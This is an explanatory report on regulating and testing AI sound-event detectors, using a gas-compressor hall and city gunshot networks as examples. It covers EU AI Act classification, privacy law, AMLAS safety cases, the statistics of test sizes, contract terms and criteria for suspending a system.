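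The hall's leak detectors probably fit this definition. The draft's examples of safety components include AI that monitors gas concentrations in explosive environments, as datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An ultrasonic detector measures sound instead of concentration, but for the same purpose. ATEX requires independent assessment of electrical equipment that the maker intends for areas where an explosive mixture is likely to occur occasionally, but not for areas where one is unlikely. A model sold only for well-ventilated halls could therefore fall outside the high-risk class, even if a nearly identical model sold for more hazardous areas fell within it.

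The high-risk rules apply to products like these from 2 August 2028. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether retraining the neural network would count as such a change. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which AI duties it can relax because product laws such as ATEX already give equal protection, so suppliers don't yet know all the duties they will face.

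The hall could become subject to the Act earlier, on 2 December 2027, if its government has designated the operator as a critical entity in the gas supply. In that case, the European Commission's draft counts AI that detects dangerous conditions or triggers a safe stop as a safety component. It excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline while separate safety systems keep working, so a system that detects worn compressor bearings by sound would probably be exempt too.

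The draft also tells operators to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A supplier might argue that the hall's conventional gas detectors are such a backup, but this argument would be weak if they missed as many leaks as the offshore detectors did.

Machinery law matters if a manufacturer builds the detector into a compressor. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions shows that an official correction moved the date from 14 January. The Regulation requires independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A network trained at the factory and unchanged in use may not count as self-evolving, so the manufacturer should settle this with an assessor early.

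The July amendment moved nearly all AI duties for machinery out of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body for occupational risk prevention, cautions that the practical effect will depend on how those requirements are worded.

### When a gunshot detector is high-risk

The status of gunshot detectors under the AI Act is uncertain because they need not identify anyone. In its section on policing, the European Commission's draft leaves real-time gunshot detection off the high-risk list because it detects sounds rather than people. A supplier could cite that passage without checking further.

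But another entry in the Act, point 5(d), covers AI used to dispatch emergency services, including the police. The draft applies it to alert systems specifically intended "to decide when or where to dispatch" those services. It lists as high-risk a wildfire system that triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to send them, even though the system only supports the staff who decide. The example city's network sends police to a point on a map, so it is probably high-risk. The same software would probably not be high-risk if it only logged gunfire for crime statistics.

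Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list. A supplier can claim an exemption for a narrow or preparatory task. The draft grants one to a tool that interprets weather data before a likely flood or fire, because analysts and a commander evaluate the result. By contrast, the reviewer in the city has less than a minute to check the software's output, and a confirmed alert sends officers out immediately. The supplier also can't avoid the rules by selling the classifier and the map as separate modules, because the draft assesses linked modules together.

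Distress detection might also fall under the entry on emotion recognition. One of the draft's high-risk examples is a system that infers the mood of a concert audience from voices, faces and movements and sends security staff where the mood turns aggressive. Detecting a raised voice doesn't count as emotion recognition, so a detector that reports "scream" is probably outside this entry, but one that reports "frightened person" is probably covered.

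The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, with no formal timetable for adoption. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, even the final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. It is safer for a city to plan for the high-risk rules.

Those rules apply to new systems of this kind from 2 December 2027. Older systems are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that installs its network before the 2027 date can therefore delay compliance by less than three years.

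### What the accuracy article requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Suppliers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backups. They must also resist attempts at manipulation, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

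The article sets no minimum recall, maximum false alarm rate or maximum position error. A supplier could declare a figure as weakly supported as ShotSpotter's 97% and argue that it was appropriate. Among the high-risk uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems can currently require an independent assessor, so the supplier of a dispatch system assesses its own compliance.

The July amendment also treats a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. A city should ask whether the security assessment behind that declaration considered hostile sounds at the microphone, or only attacks on the network and software.

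### Limits on street microphones

A system that complies with the AI Act can still break EU data protection law because of what its microphones pick up. Under that law, a recording of a recognisable voice is personal data, and large-scale monitoring of public places requires an impact assessment in advance.

France has the clearest decisions on street microphones. In October 2019 its data protection authority, the CNIL, warned Saint-Étienne about a plan to detect sounds such as screams, gunshots and breaking glass in one district. The microphones would have picked up conversations continuously, and the CNIL found no legal basis for that.

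In July 2024 the Orléans administrative court ruled the city's sound detection scheme unlawful. Under a 2021 agreement with the company Sensivic, detectors would analyse sound on the device and alert the operators of the city's cameras to abnormal noises. The city argued that this involved no personal data, but the court disagreed because the linked cameras could identify people. The court also did not consider the system necessary for the mayor's policing work, even if it was useful.

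The ruling comes from a lower court and concerns French law, so another country could authorise such a system by statute. But the ruling shows that a supplier can't settle the privacy question just by promising not to store audio.

Privacy law also limits testing. A month of ordinary street sound, recorded to set the alert threshold, would include many conversations. The city could store only the detector's scores and audio from staged gunshots, but then nobody could listen to what caused the false alarms. Keeping a few seconds of audio around each alert is a reasonable compromise where the law allows the microphones at all.

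Testing is easier in the hall because its leak detectors analyse sound above 12,000 Hz, where little speech is intelligible. The plant can avoid most of the problem of recording speech by filtering out lower frequencies before it stores any audio. Microphones that monitor the compressors for mechanical faults also pick up speech, so the plant has to tell workers about them and limit who can listen.

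In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act bans intentionally recording a conversation that the speakers could reasonably expect to be private, unless one of them consents. People talking loudly in a street often have no such expectation. Some states are stricter. California requires everyone's consent for confidential conversations, and Massachusetts bans most secret recording. In a Massachusetts murder case, a judge excluded a street argument recorded by ShotSpotter sensors in New Bedford, ruling the recording an illegal interception. A city can therefore lawfully use the sensors to locate a shot but be unable to use the voices they record.

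### Regulation by contract

No US federal law sets a minimum performance for gunshot detectors, so much of the regulation comes from cities' contracts. Some cities, including Oakland, also require the city council to approve surveillance technology and review annual reports on it.

Contract terms are binding, but a city can enforce performance terms only if it measures performance. Chicago never found SoundThinking in breach of contract, even though its sensors missed shootings. The 95% accuracy in the city's new tender could be equally hard to enforce unless the contract defines accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 shootings and the system sends 700 alerts, of which 665 are real. Then 95% of its alerts are correct (precision), but it detects only 66.5% of the shootings (recall). A contract should state which measure it uses, which shots count, how close in time and distance an alert must be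 to the shooting, and who collects the evidence.

### Product tests for other alarms

Buyers of most other alarms can ask for a standard test.

| Alarm | European standard | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke detector | EN 54-7 | Response to standard fires, including smouldering wood and burning plastic foam |
| Flammable gas detector | EN 60079-29-1 | Readings and response time at known gas concentrations |
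| Ultrasonic leak detector | EN 50724 | Response to ultrasound, with a defined reference leak |
| Acoustic glass-break detector | EN 50131-2-7-1 | Detection of breaking glass, false alarms and tampering, by security grade |
| Gunshot detector | No recognised equivalent | – |
| General sound event detector | No recognised equivalent | – |

The smoke standard has the most legal force because EU construction law requires fire detectors for buildings to pass it in an independent assessment. In the United States, the smoke alarm standard UL 217 also includes a false-alarm test that involves broiling hamburgers near the detector. An equivalent test for gunshot detectors would use a fixed set of live or recorded shots, fireworks and backfires at set distances. DCASE ranks research systems on shared recordings, but it doesn't certify products or set a pass mark.

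The amended AI Act creates a category for assessors competent in AI that processes "signal and audio data", so the EU may soon have qualified assessors but no gunshot-detection test for them to use. Smoke behaves much the same in a test room as in a bedroom, but a gunshot network's results depend on the city's streets and the spacing of its sensors. Each city would therefore need live-fire tests like those in Pittsburgh, even if there were a standard laboratory test for the classifier.

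### Binding, voluntary and missing

| | Compressor hall (EU) | City network (EU) | City network (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding now | Explosion-risk assessment, ATEX, data protection | Data protection and national policing law | Wiretap laws, local ordinances, the contract |
| Binding later | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 if the detector is part of a machine; AI Act from December 2027 or August 2028 if high-risk | AI Act from December 2027 if high-risk; August 2030 for older public systems | No federal performance rule scheduled |
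| Voluntary | IEC 61508 and 61511, TR 5469, EN 50724 | The Commission's guidelines | Independent live-fire tests |
| Missing | A finished standard for AI in safety functions | A minimum recall and a standard test | A minimum recall and a standard test |

A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into the purchase contract. The hall's operator could require EN 50724 and a site test with staged leaks. The city has no standard to cite, so it has to write its own test before inviting bids, while suppliers still have a reason to accept the test.

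## Assembling the evidence for approval and for withdrawal

After the tests required by a contract, someone still has to decide whether the results justify switching the system on. A safety case sets out the grounds for that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. A case for one compressor hall therefore doesn't carry over to another hall, or to the same hall if the detector is given more authority.

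### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building a safety case while engineers develop the software. The method has six stages, and if any stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

In Stage 1, the team decides how much of the site's safety depends on the learned software. It starts from the hazards of the whole site and assigns the sound detector its share of the safety requirements. These requirements do not yet mention recall or any other machine-learning measure. In the hall, for example, the detector might have to raise the alarm soon after a leak starts, wherever the leak is. Conventional gas detectors can reduce the sound detector's share. So can a person who checks its output, if the team allows for people's tendency to trust machines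 too much.

In stage 2, the team turns this into numerical targets, such as reporting 95% of leaks of 25 grams a second with all compressors running. AMLAS always includes robustness requirements too, which cover conditions that differ from those in the training data. Experts then check, by review or simulation, that a detector meeting the targets would make the site safe.

Stage 3 deals with data. The recordings must be relevant to the site, cover its conditions, carry accurate labels and contain enough examples of each important sound. The way labels are decided can make a large difference. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

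The team divides the data into one set for building the model, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification, which the developers never see. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the detector fail, especially combinations of difficult conditions. They can't cover every case, since 60 positions in the hall, 16 combinations of running compressors and three leak sizes already make 2,880. The team therefore has to record which cases it left out and why that is acceptable.

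Stage 4 is training, with a log of decisions such as the choice of threshold. In stage 5, people sufficiently independent of the developers test every requirement on the verification set. Mathematical proofs can contribute, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving a network ignores tiny changes to one image's pixels is little help in judging how it will perform in rain. The audio guarantees described earlier have the same limitation, because they cover only changes too quiet to matter. Stage 6 consists of installing the software on the real equipment, testing the whole system and recording its errors.

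The full AMLAS process requires a lot of paperwork, with 34 pieces of evidence according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that the method has users in healthcare, cars and aerospace. AMLAS is designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before installation, so it suits the hall's leak detector better than an anomaly detector, which learns from normal sound only. It covers only the learned component, so the plant also has to make a wider safety case for its valves, sirens and staff.

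### A short case for the compressor hall

The hall's case could begin with the claim that the ultrasonic detectors report, within 15 seconds, at least 95% of natural gas leaks of 25 grams a second or more, and cause at most one false evacuation a quarter.

The claim applies only when the four compressors are handling gas at about 40 bar, the ventilation is on, the eight microphones hang where the drawings show them, and the conventional gas detectors are working. If the plant added a fifth compressor, the claim would not apply until the plant had tested again.

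| Sub-claim | Evidence to collect | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the network learned from sounds like those in the hall | The supplier's list of training recordings, compared with recordings of the hall in each operating state | The supplier may have few recordings of leaks beside compressors of this type |
| Model: this software version finds 95% of leaks at the chosen threshold | 60 staged leaks across the hall, with no misses | A machined test nozzle may sound different from a cracked weld |
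| Sensors: the plant learns of a blocked or dead microphone within about 16 minutes | Self-test logs, and a trial with tape over each microphone | The self-test can't reveal new scaffolding between a microphone and a compressor |
| Response: people leave, and the gas supply closes in time | Timed drills on every shift, with a shutdown command within 30 seconds | Staff may react more slowly after a few false alarms |

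Reviewers should spend most of their time on the last column. The plant can address some doubts by staging a few leaks from a loosened flange on a nitrogen line and by checking the sight lines whenever scaffolding goes up. If nobody can resolve a doubt, the claim has to be narrower. This claim therefore leaves out the hall's limit of one false shutdown in two years, because no test of reasonable length can confirm it.

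### How many tests are enough

If a detector has recall R, and each trial is independent, its chance of catching n leaks in a row is Rⁿ. A clean test supports 95% recall, at 95% confidence, if a detector with exactly 95% recall would have had no more than a 5% chance of passing:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 59. A test can also allow for a few misses, but it then needs more trials.

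| Misses allowed | Trials to support 90% recall | Trials to support 95% recall | Trials to support 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| Two | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| Three | 76 | 153 | 773 |

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest trials but rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true recall of 99% has a 55% chance of passing a 59-trial test with no misses allowed. Its chance rises to 76% with 93 trials and one miss allowed, and to 87% with 124 trials and two misses allowed.

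The plant has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 59 trials but extends the test to 93 after seeing one miss, a detector with 95% recall has about a 7.5% chance of approval instead of 5%, because the detector gets a second attempt.

For false alarms, the plant measures operating time instead of counting trials. If false alarms occur at random, once every M days on average, the chance of none in T days is e^(−T/M). This chance falls to 5% when T is about three times M, so about 90 sensor-days without a false alarm support a rate below one in 30 days for each sensor. A test that allows one false alarm needs about 142 sensor-days.

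The hall's limit of one false evacuation a quarter covers all eight microphones together, so showing that the hall meets it takes about nine months of operation without a false evacuation. Showing that the limit on false shutdowns is met would take six years. The plant can estimate the rate sooner by logging how often one microphone in a pair triggers alone and how often the same noise triggers both, but the safety case should present the result as an estimate.

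### Spreading the trials

Trials in one place are not independent, because whatever makes the detector succeed or fail there will probably do so again. Suppose a metal casing hides every leak in a tenth of the hall, and the system catches every leak elsewhere. If leaks are equally likely everywhere, its true recall is 90%. If a team releases 59 leaks from one randomly chosen spot, the system has a 90% chance of catching them all and passing. If the team chooses a new random spot for each leak, that chance is 0.2%.

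Survey statisticians use a formula that estimates how many independent trials a clustered test is worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number at each place, and ρ measures how similar the results at one place are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, 60 leaks at six places provide as much information as about 11 independent trials, while 60 leaks at 30 places provide as much as 40. With the same ρ, the 162 test incidents at nine places in Pittsburgh provide as much as about 17.

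The plant could divide its floor into 60 rectangles of 4 by 3.3 metres and create one leak in each, at a random height and in a random direction. This varies the distance to the microphones. Running the tests in random order over several weeks also spreads them across shifts, compressor loads and temperatures. A city's tests need to cover a similar range of wind, rain, traffic and times of night.

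A test that mixes operating states supports a claim only about average recall across them. If the 60 leaks cover four states equally, detecting all 15 in one state supports a recall of only 82% for that state. If the plant is most worried about one state, such as start-up, it should run the full 59 trials in that state. False alarm tests also need varied conditions. Nine sensors produce 90 sensor-days in ten days, but ten dry days in May provide no evidence about false alarms during thunderstorms.

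### What "95% accuracy" could mean in Chicago

Chicago's tender asks for 95% accuracy, citywide coverage and reports within 60 seconds. The accuracy figure could mean precision, recall or another measure. It is unclear whether any existing system can meet the specification, according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*.

Suppose the city has 1,000 outdoor shootings in one year, and a system sends 905 alerts, 860 of them real. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

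| Reading of "accuracy" | Result | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are gunfire | 860 of 905, or 95% | Investigation of a random sample of alerts |
| Share of shootings that produce an alert | 860 of 1,000, or 86% | Unannounced live fire, plus hospital records |
| Share of real alerts sent within 60 seconds | 817 of 860, or 95% | A clock at the test gun, compared with the dispatcher's log |
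| Share of real alerts within 25 metres | 774 of 860, or 90% | Live fire at surveyed points |
| Share of shootings reported on time and in the right place | 735 of 1,000, or 74% | All the live-fire measurements, on the same shots |

The supplier could truthfully advertise 95% even though a quarter of shootings produced no alert that met the limits. SoundThinking uses "accuracy" for both the 90% in its contracts and the 97% it advertises, and cites an analysis by the firm Edgeworth Analytics as independent confirmation of the 97%.

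Even on the first reading, precision is uncertain because investigators can't resolve every alert. If they examine 200 alerts and find that 60 were gunfire, 10 were something else and 130 could not be resolved, the precision is anywhere from 30% to 95%. The contract should require both ends of that range to be reported.

The other terms in the specification also need definitions. The city asked for tools that "detect, vet and report" an incident within 60 seconds, as ArcaMax reported in 2024, so the limit appears to include human review. The start of the 60 seconds still needs to be defined, preferably as the first shot. "The whole city" is 235 square miles, or about 609 square kilometres, according to McDevitt (2026) in *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call*. If shootings were evenly spread, a citywide average of 95% would allow almost 12 square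 miles with no working coverage. The city would need about 1,200 sensors at two per square kilometre, and about 4,600 at the lowest density around the Pittsburgh test sites.

A testable version could look like this:

| Term | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | An alert for at least 95% of outdoor gunfire incidents citywide and 90% in each police district, for unsilenced guns above a stated calibre | 76 test incidents at different random places in each district, with at most three misses |
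| False alarms | At least 95% of alerts are gunfire, with unresolved alerts reported separately; fewer than 1% of fireworks produce an alert | A random sample of alerts each month, and 299 staged fireworks with no alert |
| Delay | At least 95% of alerts reach the dispatcher within 60 seconds of the first shot, including review | Timing of the same test incidents |
| Position | At least 95% of alerts are within 25 metres of the gun | Surveyed positions of the same test incidents |

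With 22 districts, the first test requires 1,672 incidents. A system that passes in every district has missed at most 66 of them, which also supports 95% recall for the whole city if every district counts equally. A system whose true recall is 99% in every district would pass in all 22 about 85% of the time.

The planned pilot would show less than this. All six districts first chosen had ShotSpotter before, as Hecke reports, so a trial there would not test coverage of other parts of the city. The pilot may also include ZeroEyes, which looks for visible guns in security-camera footage, according to Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026). Detecting a visible gun, which may never be fired, requires a different test from detecting the sound of a shot, so a shared accuracy figure would be meaningless.

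Bids were due on 11 April 2025, according to the City of Chicago's *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Gun Violence Detection Technology* (2025), so the city has had time to arrange a better test. Several suppliers could have set up sensors in the same streets and recorded the same test shots, which would have shared the cost and made their results comparable.

### From recordings to limited use

A site can stop at any of five stages if the results are poor, and the cheapest stages come first.

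The plant can test the detector on thousands of recorded sounds in a day, including last July's fireworks. This can reveal a weak classifier before anyone installs a sensor, but it doesn't test the microphones, their positions or the echoes on site. The plant should feed the recordings directly into the detector's software, because most loudspeakers can't reproduce the hall's ultrasonic band.

The next step is silent running, in which the installed system only logs its detections, as in the compressor trial described earlier. This is the main source of evidence on false alarms. In the hall, a technician with a portable gas detector should check each detection immediately. The choice is harder for a city, because the system may detect a real shooting that nobody phones in. Since a victim may need help, the city should report any detection that a reviewer considers almost certain and mark it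 in the log, even though this slightly complicates the comparison with callers.

Seeded live tests then measure recall, delay and position. The team mixes real test events with harmless ones, such as fireworks or the opening of a relief valve, at times the reviewers don't know. A supervisor holds the schedule so that no patrol car is sent to a test. In the hall, the team can release nitrogen or compressed air, as in the European standard, because releasing natural gas would create the hazard the detectors are meant to prevent.

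A red team plays the attacker. It tries to defeat the site's protections with tape, air hoses, loud noise, recordings and a replaced audio stream, and changes its methods when one fails. The sample sizes above don't apply to this testing, because a real attacker would repeat whatever worked. One reliable way to hide a leak is a serious finding even if 50 other attempts failed. The team should report separately on hiding real events and planting false ones.

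Limited use is the last stage. For the first six months, the plant could let the hall's detectors trigger an evacuation but not close the gas supply. A city could start with a few districts, chosen at random from those that want the system, and add the others later. Random selection would also let the city measure whether the system speeds up police responses, without the weakness of Chicago's before-and-after comparison.

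### Checks after approval

The conditions behind an approval change as machines wear, buildings go up and suppliers update their software. Scheduled test sounds are the most direct way to check that the detector still works. For example, the plant could release one leak a week at a random place on the hall floor. A year of weekly tests without a miss would by itself support a claim of 94% recall. If recall fell to 70%, the plant would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one miss within eight weeks, but a fall to 90% would go unnoticed for that long about 43% of the time.

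Drift checks use ordinary sound, so they can run every day. At approval, the plant finds the score that one window in 1,000 exceeds, which should be well below the alarm threshold. Each sensor's scores should then exceed it about nine times a day. A rise to 30 suggests that the background has changed and that false alarms may follow. A fall to zero may mean that the microphone has become less sensitive. Drift checks don't measure recall directly, so they can't replace the weekly leaks.

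Every model update needs a new test before it goes live. The plant should run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings and compare the results event by event, because a version that finds eight more leaks but misses five that the old one found can still have a better overall score. The plant should then repeat the staged leaks at the new threshold. Some of the stored recordings should be new each time, since developers gradually learn what an old test contains. The supplier must not install updates without permission, and the site should keep the previous version ready.

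The incident record should list each miss, false alarm and late alert, along with the software version, threshold, sensor condition and what staff found. It should also include near misses, such as a leak that only one microphone in a pair detected.

Outsiders need access to these records because the supplier and the buyer both have reasons to defend their decision. McDevitt reports that the Chicago analysis of response times relied on a public data portal and a records request. A contract can make such access routine by giving the city ownership of the data on alert times, positions, outcomes and sensor faults, and the right to publish it. The contract should also let an independent auditor stage tests without warning the supplier. Audio needs tighter limits, for the privacy reasons discussed earlier.

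### Limits that trigger suspension

Before approving a system, a site should set the limits that would trigger its suspension, because once people depend on the system, they can always find a reason to wait for another month of data before suspending it.

| Trigger | Compressor hall | City network |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tests | Two misses in the last ten weekly leaks | More than three misses in 76 test incidents |
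| False alarms | Two false evacuations in a quarter | More than 10% of a month's sampled alerts confirmed as harmless |
| Failed sensors | Both microphones in a pair | So many that the expected position error exceeds 25 metres |
| Software | Any update without a new test | The same |
| What takes over | Staff patrol with portable gas detectors, or the compressor stops | Police respond to callers, and the system only logs |

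These limits should rarely stop a good system. A leak detector with 99% recall has about a 0.4% chance of missing two or more of any given ten tests. If its recall fell to 70%, that chance would be 85%. A hall that averages one false evacuation a year would reach its limit in about 3% of quarters.

A suspended detector can sometimes stay on. If the hall's detectors miss leaks, the plant should stop relying on them but leave the alarm connected, because it may still catch the next leak. If they cause false evacuations, the alarm can go only to the control room until someone finds the cause. The city has to tell residents when it suspends its sensors, because people in some cities called 911 less often after the sensors were installed. The plan should also name who can order a suspension and which tests the system must pass to return to service.

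Contract renewal is an obvious time for cities to apply such limits. Phoenix renewed a $6 million gunshot detection contract in December 2026 despite limited data showing that the technology works, according to *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026). A contract could instead end automatically unless published test results met its terms.

### When testing costs too much

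One objection is that assembling this evidence costs too much for events that hardly ever happen. A plant may never have had a serious leak, and a supplier might spend more on showing that a detector works than on building it.

Tests for the two example hazards would take fewer resources than people might assume. Sixty leaks of 25 grams a second, lasting 30 seconds each, use 45 kilograms of gas, or about five large cylinders of nitrogen. In Chicago, a crew of five that tested four places an hour would need about 2,100 officer-hours for all 1,672 incidents, which is what Chicago police used to spend every four weeks searching after ShotSpotter alerts. However, residents would hear a lot of gunfire, and some of the randomly chosen places would be unsuitable.

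The objection is much stronger for faults that would wreck a machine and for claims of very high reliability. Nobody will stage 3,000 leaks to show that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000. Sharing results between sites helps with the model, but each site still has its own noise and sensor positions.

In these cases the site can give the detector a smaller role instead of accepting weaker evidence for a large one. Suppose a plant can stage only ten leaks. Ten detections in ten well-spread trials support a recall of 74%, which is too low for a detector that people's lives depend on. But if conventional detectors miss 35 leaks in 100, adding a second system with 74% recall would reduce that to about nine, provided that the two miss leaks independently. Rejecting the second system because the trials didn't demonstrate 95% recall would leave the plant less safe. It can serve as an extra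 alarm, as long as its false alarms are tolerable and nobody treats a lack of alarms as proof that there is no leak.

A sound event detector approved for a small role can take on a larger one without anyone deciding that it should, for example when a plant cancels inspections because the detector's log shows no problems. The approval should therefore list the inspections and other detectors that must stay in place, and removing any of them should require a new safety case.
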